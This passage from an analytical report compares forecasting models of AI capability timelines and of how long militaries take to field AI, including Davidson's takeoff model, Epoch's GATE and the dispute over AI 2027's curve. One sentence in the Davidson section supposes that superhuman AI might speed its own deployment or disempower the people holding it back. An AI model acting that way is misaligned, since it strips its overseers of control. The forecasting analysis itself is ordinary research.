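An adoption lag could make a pre-emptive attack either less or more likely. Suppose the leading country reaches a decisive capability today but needs three years to field it. The trailing country then has three years to copy the technology, build defences or negotiate, and Pruet and colleagues note that a country which believes it has time to respond is less likely to attack pre-emptively. Slow fielding by the Pentagon might therefore reassure Beijing a little, and a 30-day fielding target might do the opposite. But the trailing country could also use those three years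 to attack before the leader is ready. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the trailing country thinks it can catch up.

Fielded AI can also have abrupt effects. Pruet and colleagues give the example of traps in military planning, which are moves that look attractive until someone thinks enough steps ahead. An AI that doesn't plan quite far enough to see a trap is no help, but one that plans slightly further can set traps its opponent cannot see. Steady improvement in a military's AI could therefore suddenly increase what the military can do, with no change in the adoption lag.

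One proposed measure, "Compute Mobilization Latency", could replace some of the guesswork. It is the time from a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose until that capacity is online. Governments could test it in an exercise, as they do with other kinds of mobilization. It would cover only one step of fielding, leaving out approval, training and trust.

The table gives the lag each work implies. Only the general claims about slow institutions come directly from the works. The numbers for AI 2027 are inferences from its dates.

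| Work | Implied lag | Closest model | What the inference rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, cyber operations | About a month to first use, a year to a large effect | Almost no lag | Officials see Agent-2 and the President authorizes attacks in February 2027; US agents are slowing China by 40% in February 2028 |
| AI 2027, race ending, weapons | Up to a year to first production, one to two years to new arsenals | Threshold, with some bootstrapping | Superintelligence in December 2027; factories make weapons in 2028; both sides have new arsenals in 2029 |
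| AI 2027, slowdown ending, weapons | One to three months to first production | Threshold, with some bootstrapping | Safer-3 in February 2028, superintelligence in April, drones and missiles in May |
| *Situational Awareness* | None given; the leader must not be slower than its rival by as much as its lead | Threshold | A lead of one to three years compared with the 1991 war |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | None given; depends on policy | No single model | Proposals on drones and on command and control |
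| *AI as Normal Technology* | Decades for the economy; military AI excluded | High lag floor, close to a fixed lag | Organizations and institutions limit diffusion |
| Sarma and colleagues | None given; both sides of the dispute presented | Threshold for planning | Triggers such as AI that completes multiweek software projects |
| Pruet and colleagues, including Danzig | Well over ten years for security institutions | High lag floor | Two and ten years are both short compared with institutional change; assimilation decides military impact |

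## What economic models assume about adoption

In two of the best-known economic models of AI, there is no lag between the date when AI can do a task and the date when it starts doing it. Readers can check this because an economist who models AI has to write an equation for how much work AI does, while a scenario writer can leave the adoption lag unstated.

### Davidson's takeoff model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. Davidson calls this period takeoff. In his model, the share of tasks AI can automate depends on effective compute, which is the computation used in the largest training run, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. His best guess is that automating all the tasks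 takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20%.

The model then simulates how fast developers cover that distance as spending rises and AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms. The median takeoff across 10,000 simulations lasts 2.9 years. One in ten is shorter than 0.8 years and one in ten is longer than 12.5. These 2023 estimates depend heavily on how hard advanced AI is to train. When Davidson lowered the training requirement about 100,000-fold, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

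Davidson's model assumes that AI automates each task as soon as it can, which he lists as a limitation. In his best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about five years under this assumption and about 12 if AI automates nothing along the way. A real adoption lag would put the length somewhere between. He expects the lag to be short in AI research and chip production, because that work doesn't face customers and so attracts less regulation and distrust.

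### The year inside "readily"

Davidson's milestones refer to tasks that AI could "readily" automate, meaning that organizations would profit from making the necessary changes to their engineering and workflows and could finish them within one year if they made it a priority. The year is a limit on integration time, and the model does not add it to the milestone dates.

A forecaster who adds a military's usual adoption lag to a date from Davidson's model will count some integration time twice. Suppose AI can first do a job in 2030, but only after three years of custom integration, and that by 2032 newer AI needs only one year. The model treats the job as "readily" automatable in 2032. If a military takes six years to adopt a system once it is technically possible, it will have this one in 2036, but adding six years to the model's date gives 2038.

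Many military tasks would fail the one-year test today, since getting a single authority to operate takes 12 to 18 months, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Taken strictly, the 100% milestone, at which AI could readily automate every cognitive task, therefore assumes that the Pentagon could reduce its adoption lag to a year or less if it tried. Military work is such a small part of the world economy, though, that leaving it out would hardly change the results.

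Davidson distinguishes this necessary lag from the actual lag, which can be much longer because organizations have other priorities. He thinks better AI may shrink the actual lag towards the necessary one. This resembles a lag that falls smoothly towards a floor of up to a year, but he gives no equation.

### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

The 2.9-year figure covers growth in what AI could do. Davidson treats impact takeoff, the growth of AI's actual effect on the world, separately and expects it to be slower overall because of delays such as human caution. Competition could limit those delays in strategically important fields, which presumably include defence. He also makes an exception for AI well above human level, which might speed up its own deployment or disempower the people who were holding it back. Most of AI's impact could then arrive suddenly, after years of little effect.

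Whether delays slow impact takeoff depends on how they change. If capability takeoff lasts $D$ years, organizations take $L_{20}$ years to adopt the weaker AI at its start and $L_{100}$ to adopt the stronger AI at its end, then impact takeoff lasts

$$D + L_{100} - L_{20}.$$

If capability takeoff lasts three years and the adoption lag is constant, impact takeoff also lasts three years, because the lag delays its start and end equally. If the lag falls from three years to one over that period, impact takeoff lasts one year. If it falls from five years to one, the stronger AI from the end of capability takeoff enters service a year before the weaker AI from the start would have. A falling lag can therefore make military change abrupt even when AI improves gradually.

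Adoption delays slow impact takeoff only if they grow as AI improves or if they differ between organizations, so that the slowest adopters prolong it. The second condition, which is easy to believe, describes the gap between a technology's first fielding and its diffusion to other organizations.

Davidson used his judgement to allow for deployment lags and other frictions. He generally lengthened takeoff by about 30%, but added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff lasting under a year, mostly because AI capability might jump. His median stayed at three years, while the 90th percentile rose from 12.5 years to 20. He warns that economic growth in his simulations is probably too fast. World output doubles in about eight months near the end, which would require businesses to adopt AI almost instantly.

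### Epoch AI's GATE

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of how automation by AI might change the world economy. It borrows Davidson's idea of a distance in effective compute. Let $C$ be the effective compute behind the best AI, including an allowance for letting it think longer, and let $C_{\text{full}}$ be the amount needed to automate every task. If automation starts to rise $\Delta$ orders of magnitude below that point, the share of tasks AI can do is

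$$f = f_0 + (1-f_0)\left(1-\frac{\log_{10}(C_{\text{full}}/C)}{\Delta}\right),$$

where $f_0$ is the share already automated at the start. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points until AI can do everything.

The model numbers tasks from 0 to 1 in order of difficulty. The labour that goes into task $i$ is

$$X_i(t) = \begin{cases} P_i(t)+N_i(t) & \text{if } i \le f(t) \\ P_i(t) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

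where $P_i$ is the number of people and $N_i$ the number of "digital workers", meaning AI doing the work of one person each. The same date $t$ appears throughout, so digital workers can start on a task the moment AI becomes able to do it. How many start depends on the price of computing. Somebody has to pay for them, but nobody has to test, approve or learn to use them.

Adding an adoption lag of $L$ years would only require replacing $f(t)$ with $f(t-L)$. Suppose, for example, that $\Delta$ is four, nothing is automated at the start, and effective compute grows tenfold each year. AI then becomes able to do another 25% of tasks every year. When AI can do all of them, an organization with a three-year lag uses it for 25% of tasks, and one with a one-year lag uses it for 75%.

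GATE does include frictions, but they apply to building things. A society that expands its stock of equipment quickly pays more for each unit. If $x$ is the amount added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, ordinary capital costs

$$1+\frac{a_K x}{2}$$

times its normal price, and computing hardware costs

$$\frac{(1+a_Q x)^{\chi}-1}{\chi a_Q x}$$

times its normal price. The default values are one year for $a_K$, two years for $a_Q$ and four for $\chi$. The penalty for hardware is much steeper because chipmaking depends on specialized suppliers, and a new chip factory takes about two years to start production. The table gives the price multiples that follow from these defaults.

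| Added in a year, as a share of existing stock | Ordinary capital | Computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 200% | 2.0 | 39 |

(One of *GATE*'s explanations overstates the cost for ordinary capital. It describes about 70% of the money as lost when a year's investment equals the whole existing stock. By the equation, about 73% becomes new capital and 27% is lost.)

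These costs slow the arrival of better AI and limit how many copies run, but they don't delay the use of AI that already exists. For a military, they describe how a weapon spreads better than how it is first fielded. A force that wants to double its stock of drones in a year might pay 50% more for each if drones are like ordinary equipment, or ten times as much if their parts are as hard to make as advanced chips. In either case, spending more gets the drones sooner, but it rarely speeds up an approval.

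Users of GATE can also switch on three other frictions:

- Workers whose tasks AI takes over can be unable to move to other tasks. By default they move instantly.
- Decision makers can undervalue research on chips and algorithms, so they spend less on it.
- Decision makers can be unsure whether automation will stall before it reaches every task, so they invest more cautiously until they learn the answer.

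The restriction on workers is the closest to an adoption problem, since it concerns what an organization does after AI arrives. When AI does half of all tasks in unlimited quantity and the capital stock stays the same, output under GATE's default values roughly triples if all workers move immediately to the remaining tasks, but only doubles if none can move. A military that automates its paperwork would similarly gain less if it couldn't retrain its clerks for understaffed jobs. The other two frictions reduce investment in AI and so delay capability itself.

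For forecasting military power, GATE's automation dates are the earliest possible dates of use, though this doesn't make it a poor model of what it covers. It models an economy run entirely by an imaginary planner for the benefit of consumers, and its default simulation moves in one-year steps, which would hide a lag of a few months. Epoch AI mentions regulation that stops AI from replacing judges or lawyers as a possible later addition.

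### Lags measured over two centuries

Economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn also estimated adoption lags for 15 older technologies in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), using data from 166 countries over about two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied widely between technologies and between countries, and was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn attributed at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in adoption.

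Comin and Hobijn's 45-year average can't be compared with GAO's 12 years. They count from invention, whereas GAO counts from the start of a programme, and their average includes poor countries as well as rich ones.

The finding about newer technologies seems to support a lag that shrinks as AI improves, but it ties the lag to the date of invention. A simple version is

$$L(v) = L_0 - b\,(v-v_0),$$

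where $v$ is the year of invention and $b$ is how much the lag falls for each later year. Nothing in this equation refers to what the technology can do. Telephones may have spread faster than railways because countries had become richer and better connected, and a telephone could at most help people organize its own installation. Nelson and Phelps, and later Benhabib and Spiegel, tied adoption to the education of the adopters, which also leaves out any help from the technology itself.

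The two explanations differ on whether AI speeds up projects already under way. Suppose a military is still adopting a radar invented in 2010 when AI doubles the military's process speed in 2031. If AI capability determines the lag, the remaining work on the radar takes half as long. Only newer inventions are adopted sooner if the lag depends on the invention date. Fielding records that show old and new projects speeding up in the same year would be evidence for the process-speed explanation, although a war or a change of rules could produce the same pattern.

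The historical trend can also mislead anyone who fits a curve to recent data. If lags fell by 2% a year without any contribution from AI, they would be 18% shorter after ten years. A forecaster who compared those lags with a rising AI capability index would find a strong correlation and could easily mistake it for an effect of AI.

### Capability and adoption as separate processes

The S-curve in Chen's 2026 stress test is a separate equation for adoption. With $a(t)$ for the share of tasks that AI can do, the share that firms actually automate is

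$$u(t) = d(t)\,a(t), \qquad d(t)=\frac{\bar d}{1+e^{-\kappa(t-t_0)}}.$$

Here $d$ is adoption, $\bar d$ its ceiling, $\kappa$ its speed and $t_0$ the date when it reaches half the ceiling. The gap between $a$ and $u$ represents checking, liability and integration work. With Chen's midpoint values, AI can eventually do 60% of tasks and firms adopt it for 80% of those, so it ends up doing 48% of all tasks.

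This is more realistic than assuming immediate use, but it still doesn't include an adoption lag for individual tasks. Suppose adoption stands at 50% when a new AI model raises the share of tasks that AI can do from 30% to 60%. The share actually automated jumps from 15% to 30% the same day, because firms in the economic model adopt a new capability as widely as one they have had for years. That assumption might suit an update to software everyone already uses, but it doesn't suit a new kind of weapon.

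Adoption speed, $\kappa$, is also constant, so better AI never spreads faster in the model. If the speed instead doubled every year, a climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling that takes ten years at the initial speed would take 3.0 years, the same time as the ten years of process work took.

Chen does let one kind of friction depend on AI, in a separate part of the model about middlemen such as travel agents and brokers. They earn money because customers find it hard to search and compare, and AI makes this easier. The friction $\phi$ falls with AI capability $A$ until it reaches a floor:

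$$\phi(A)=\max\{\phi_{\min},\ \phi_0e^{-\gamma A}\}.$$

A modeller could use the same form for an adoption lag, although the equation isn't about adoption. Because $A$ grows exponentially in the model, friction falls slowly at first and then quickly. If $\gamma A$ starts at 0.1 and doubles every year, for example, friction falls from 90% of its level without AI to 82% after one year, 45% after three and 4% after five, unless it reaches the floor first. Early data would look much like data from a threshold model, even though the equation has no threshold.

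The reasons for the floor include regulation, liability, the need for an accountable person, and contracts that lock customers in, all of which have military counterparts. Chen adds that AI may increase the cost of complying with regulation, in which case the floor could rise as AI improves.

### What carries over to militaries

The distinction in economic models between what AI can do and how much it is used applies easily to militaries. So does the idea that the work AI can't do limits the value of the work it can. Other parts of these models depend on markets.

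An S-curve describes many buyers who decide at different times. If each of a thousand firms has a 20% chance of adopting in any year, about half will have adopted after three years. If a military makes one central decision with the same odds, the curve gives only the probability that it has adopted by a given year. After that decision, an S-curve may describe the spread across units reasonably well. Central control can make this spread faster than in a market, since a defence secretary can order everyone to use a system, but it also lets one security office or congressional committee stop everyone at once. Firms can also copy competitors who adopted first, whereas a military may have to wait until other countries fight a war to see how well a system works.

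Davidson's definition requires adoption to be profitable, and GATE's planner buys AI when the benefits exceed the cost. In peacetime, a military gets no comparable feedback on most of what it buys. A bank with outdated software loses customers, but an army may not discover that its drones are outdated until it fights. Exercises and foreign wars give some information, though people can dispute how far it applies to their own military. The economic models should therefore work better for supply, maintenance and office work, where a military can count the hours and money saved, than for weapons.

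Secrecy affects both the lag and its measurement. Offices that can't share data or discuss their tools will learn from one another more slowly than firms do. But a government may get access to a model before the public does, which makes the lag negative if it is measured from public release. Outsiders may see a weapon only when its owner chooses to reveal it, years after units received it. Estimates based on public dates would then overstate a secretive military's lag, and a rival who relied on them might be unprepared for weapons already in use.

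The largest difference in the military case is that a rival can set the deadline. In GATE, a year's delay loses a year of extra consumption, which the planner can weigh against other losses. A military that is one year late for a war may lose it. If the chance of war is 5% a year, for example, there is a 46% chance that a war starts before a system that takes 12 years to field is ready. With a three-year lag the chance is 14%, and with a one-year lag it is 5%.

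Even this calculation assumes that war starts by chance, with the same probability every year, although a rival may choose to attack before a decisive system enters service. A model of military adoption would need to include that choice, which a model with a single planner and no opponent leaves out.

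## How the choice of model changes the forecast

Depending on the model, a system that needs ten years of process work might take a military ten calendar years to field, or less than three. The table gives the results of the earlier examples and adds how much of the work is finished after two years.

| Model | Process speed | Work done after two years | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Stays at one | 2.0 years | 10 years |
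| Bootstrapping | Doubles yearly once support tools enter service in year 3 | 2.0 years | 5.5 years |
| Smooth with a lag floor | Doubles yearly, but AI can't shorten two of the ten years | 2.0 years if the fixed step comes first, 4.3 if last | 3.3 to 4.7 years |
| Smooth | Doubles yearly | 4.3 years | 3.0 years |
| Threshold | Rises tenfold in year 2 | 2.0 years | 2.8 years |

All the parameters are illustrative, and modest changes to them alter the ranking. If AI reached the threshold 11 weeks later, the threshold model would give a longer lag than the smooth model. If AI took until year 5 to reach it, the threshold model would give a lag of 5.5 years, the same as the bootstrapping model. If the support tools arrived after one year instead of three, the bootstrapping model would give a lag of 3.9 years, shorter than the smooth model with its fixed step at the end.

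With these lags, a military would field a system that becomes available at the start of 2030 sometime between late 2032 and 2040. Early results would not narrow the range much, because the fixed, bootstrapping and threshold models all predict that the military will have finished exactly two years of work by the start of 2032. At that point, it would have eight years left in the fixed model and about ten months left in the threshold model.

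### Which inputs matter most

In the smooth model, the lag depends mainly on how often process speed doubles. It is 3.0 years if speed doubles every year, 4.3 if every two years and 5.8 if every four. The amount of work matters much less. With yearly doubling, going from nine years of process work to ten adds only about 0.13 years, or seven weeks.

The next table changes one input at a time in all five models. One column raises the process work from ten years to 12, which is close to GAO's figure for major American weapons. The last column keeps it at ten years but delays the help from AI by a year.

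| Model | Original lag | 12 years of process work | AI help starts a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10.0 years | 12.0 years | 10.0 years |
| Bootstrapping | 5.5 years | 5.9 years | 6.4 years |
| Smooth with a lag floor | 3.3 to 4.7 years | 3.5 to 5.0 years | 3.9 to 5.5 years |
| Smooth | 3.0 years | 3.2 years | 3.9 years |
| Threshold | 2.8 years | 3.0 years | 3.7 years |

Two more years of work lengthen the lag by two years in the fixed-lag model but by only two to four months in the others. Delaying AI's help by one year adds eight to eleven months in every model where AI helps. This is a problem for forecasters, who have decades of audit data on how long programmes take but no measurements of process speed.

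The effect of extra work on the lag also depends on whether AI can shorten that work and when it occurs. In the smooth model, an extra year of work that AI can't shorten adds a full year to the lag if it comes last, but only about two months if it comes first. Finding out which steps AI can't shorten, and when they occur, would therefore improve a planner's forecast more than a better estimate of the total would.

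### Two rivals

Suppose one military gets a new AI system in year 0 and needs ten years of process work to field it. Its rival gets an equivalent system in year 1 but has a lighter process and needs six years. The forecast of which military fields its system first depends on the choice of forecasting model.

| Process speed | Leader fields in | Follower fields in | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at one | Year 10 | Year 7 | Follower |
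| Doubles yearly from each side's own start | Year 3.0 | Year 3.4 | Leader |
| Doubles yearly for both sides from year 0 | Year 3.0 | Year 2.6 | Follower |
| Rises tenfold for both sides in year 2 | Year 2.8 | Year 2.5 | Follower |

With fixed lags, the follower's lighter process saves four years, which easily makes up for its one-year late start. If each side's speed starts doubling only when it gets its own AI, the lighter process saves just over seven months, which is not enough. To field first in that case, the follower would need less than 4.3 years of process work.

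The leader also keeps its advantage there only if speed doubles in less than about 22 months. If doubling took two years, the follower would be first again. So a forecaster who is sure that AI will speed up fielding, but unsure how quickly, can't say which side will be first.

The follower does better when both sides have the same process speed on any given date. This could happen if both use commercial or open-weight models, or if the follower steals the leader's models. The follower's first year of work then goes twice as fast as the leader's did. A country that leads in AI but has a heavy procurement process can therefore protect its lead by keeping its best process tools from its rival or by cutting the process work.

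A head start also loses most of its value when both sides' speed rises together. If both need ten years of process work and speed doubles yearly from year 0, the side that starts a year earlier finishes only about two months earlier. The leader completes 1.4 years of process work in its first year, but by year 3 work goes about eight times as fast as at the beginning, so the follower can do that much in two months. With fixed lags, or if each side's speed doubles from its own start, the head start stays at one year.

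Two months could still matter. If technology speeds up at the same rate as fielding, those two months contain 1.4 years of progress at the historical pace, the same amount as the leader's first year did. The follower's shorter wait would not reduce the amount of progress that happens during it.

### The dispute over AI 2027's curve

The examples so far assume we know when the AI becomes available. But a forecaster has to extrapolate that date too, and the choice of curve can move it by years. The best-documented case is an argument about the timelines model behind AI 2027.

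The model estimated when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, which would match the company's best engineer while working much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions started from AI's 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, which was 15 minutes in early 2025. It then projected when that horizon would reach the length a superhuman coder would need. One forecaster put the required length at 1.5 months, and another, Eli Lifland, put it at ten years.

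Much depended on how the time horizon would grow. The forecasters gave 45% of the weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, the time horizon after time $t$ is

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

The exponent is negative, so $H$ becomes infinite when $t = T_0/\alpha$. With the model's central values of $T_0 = 4.5$ months and $\alpha = 10\%$, this happens after 45 months, even without accounting for AI speeding up AI research.

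In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which pointed out that neither the starting time horizon nor the required one appears in $T_0/\alpha$. An AI that could do only a nanosecond of work would therefore reach an infinite time horizon on the same day as one that could do 15 minutes. A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

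Lifland and his colleagues replied later that year in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They argue that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If the forecast started one doubling lower, at 7.5 minutes, the first doubling would then take five months and the horizon would become infinite after 50 months instead of 45. This answers the nanosecond example well, but it doesn't show that the curve has the right shape.

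Two curves that titotal fitted to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters, match the past almost equally well. By 2030, one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. In the same critique, titotal sets out six curves that someone could defend by choosing which data to trust, but endorses none of them.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
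| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating curve fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic curve that levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

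The two fastest curves have already proved wrong, because the longest time horizon reported in late 2026 is about a work week, even at 50% success, which is easier to reach than 80%. The other four could still be right about at least one of the two dates.

Lifland and colleagues agree that many curves fit the data, and defend theirs mainly on conceptual grounds. The time horizon measures task length by how long the tasks take people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also expect the skills behind long projects, such as planning and noticing mistakes, to carry over between projects better than specialized knowledge does, which should make later doublings easier.

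titotal doubts this, because AI learns from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of year-long ones. The argument from infinity is fairly convincing about where the curve ends up, but it leaves open whether the curve bends upwards at a horizon of a week or of a decade. A military planner needs to know exactly that.

#### A bug in the speed-up

Some of the disagreement came from an error in the code. In the model, AI made research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and, in Lifland's median estimate, would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time of the superhuman coder. Halfway between, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the speed that AI adds, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a total speed-up of 1.87. titotal noticed the problem by running the model backwards, which implied that research in 2022 was much slower than it would have been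 without AI.

Fixing this one error moved the median date by nine months. According to Lifland and colleagues, all the corrections together moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

The same choice arises with process speed. Suppose that AI now makes fielding 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, and will make it 8.5 times as fast in five years. Process work that would take ten years without AI then takes 3.8 years if the whole multiplier grows exponentially, and 4.5 years if only the part above 1 does. Two forecasters who agree on the current and five-year speeds could therefore differ by more than eight months.

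#### How much the curve explains

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a replacement for the earlier model. With median parameters, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on an exponential one, a difference of 20 months. The new model predicts December 2031, about five years later than the old superexponential forecast. Most of that shift comes from changes other than the shape of the curve. About two years come from assuming that AI helps less before it can fully automate coding. Revised parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each add about a year.

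In the new model, the curve matters even more. With Daniel Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, switching to an exponential curve delays the forecast date for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. But an exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months gives 2030, so the choice of which years of data to extrapolate can undo most of the effect of changing the curve.

In 2026 AI Futures Project added two other methods, partly because people disagree strongly about the time-horizon curve. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the group acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views.

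The shape of the curve affects the lag much less than it affects the AGI date. If process speed doubles after one year and each later doubling takes 10% less time, ten years of process work takes 2.9 years, compared with 3.0 under steady doubling. The results are close because speed doubles only about three times before the work is done. By contrast, a time horizon has to double about ten times to get from 15 minutes to 1.5 work months, and 16 times to reach ten work years. A superexponential curve could therefore bring the AGI date forward by years while hardly changing how long fielding takes afterwards.

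### When both the date and the lag are uncertain

If the lag between AGI and its effect on military power is fixed and known, a forecaster can add it to a forecast of the AGI date to predict when military power will change. If the lag varies or is uncertain, adding a single number, say three years, can mislead, even if that number is a good estimate of the average lag.

When the possible delays have long tails, adding the median delay for each stage doesn't give the median total delay, as titotal also notes about the timelines model. Suppose AGI has a constant yearly chance of arriving and, once it exists, fielding has a constant yearly chance of being completed. If the median wait is four years for each, the median for both together is 9.7 years, not eight.

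A bigger problem is that AGI's arrival date and the adoption lag probably depend on each other. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2029 or 2037, and the lag is equally likely to be one year or five. The average fielding date is 2036 in every row of the table, but the chance that AGI is in military use by the end of 2030 ranges from zero to one half, depending on how the arrival date and the lag are related.

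| Relation between date and lag | Possible fielding dates | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Three years added to every date | 2032 or 2040 | 0% |
| Unrelated | 2030, 2034, 2038 or 2042 | 25% |
| Early AGI has the short lag | 2030 or 2042 | 50% |
| Late AGI has the short lag | 2034 or 2038 | 0% |

Early AGI could go with either a shorter or a longer adoption lag. The lag would be shorter if the same rapid progress drives both. For example, suppose a forecaster expects AGI in five years, with the adoption process doubling in speed every year after that, so that fielding takes three more years. If all AI progress is half as fast, AGI arrives in ten years and fielding takes another 4.3, or 14.3 years in total. If progress is twice as fast, the total is 4.4 years. Adding a fixed three-year lag to each AGI date would give 13 and 5.5 years, which is too early in the slow case and too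 late in the fast one.

Late AGI would have a short adoption lag if the AI that does process work kept improving while AGI was delayed, perhaps because AGI needs an ability that paperwork doesn't. The lag is then calculated in the same way as for a head start. If process speed is already doubling every year, a one-year delay in AGI's arrival delays its entry into service by only about two months.

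Forecasters disagree about a similar question in AI research. In AI Futures Project's simulations, early automation of coding tends to go with a fast takeoff, the progress from automated coding to superintelligence. The feedback from better research judgement is at least as strong as in AI 2027's model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those with a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure the relation is right. He suggests that if AGI comes late, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated, and takeoff could be extremely fast. Nobody seems to have estimated the equivalent relation for military adoption.

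The AGI date may also mean something different from what a planner assumes. Since its mid-2026 update, AI Futures Project has forecast when AI would reach each milestone if development went as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Adding a lag to such a date gives an early estimate of fielding because it leaves out slowdowns like the pauses at AI companies in 2026. The dates also change quickly. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Expert surveys are even less stable. Sarma and colleagues point out that question wording alone can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, which is more than the difference between the shortest and longest lags in the comparison at the start of this section.

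A more useful forecast would give a separate lag for each possible AGI date and state the other conditions it assumes, such as how good the AI already in military offices is by then. Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with forecasts built around conditional questions so that decision makers can see how their choices would change the outcome. A military could ask, for example, how much sooner it would field AGI that arrived in 2030 if it bought better process tools in 2027.

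The forecast could also allow for delays that its equations leave out. To account for unknown bottlenecks in AI research, one of AI Futures Project's forecasters gives each simulation a 25% chance of a minimum takeoff length of six months. A military forecaster could treat the lag floor the same way. If there is a 25% chance that two of the ten years of process work are a fixed step at the end, and otherwise no floor, the median lag is still 3.0 years, but there is a 25% chance that the lag is 4.7 years.
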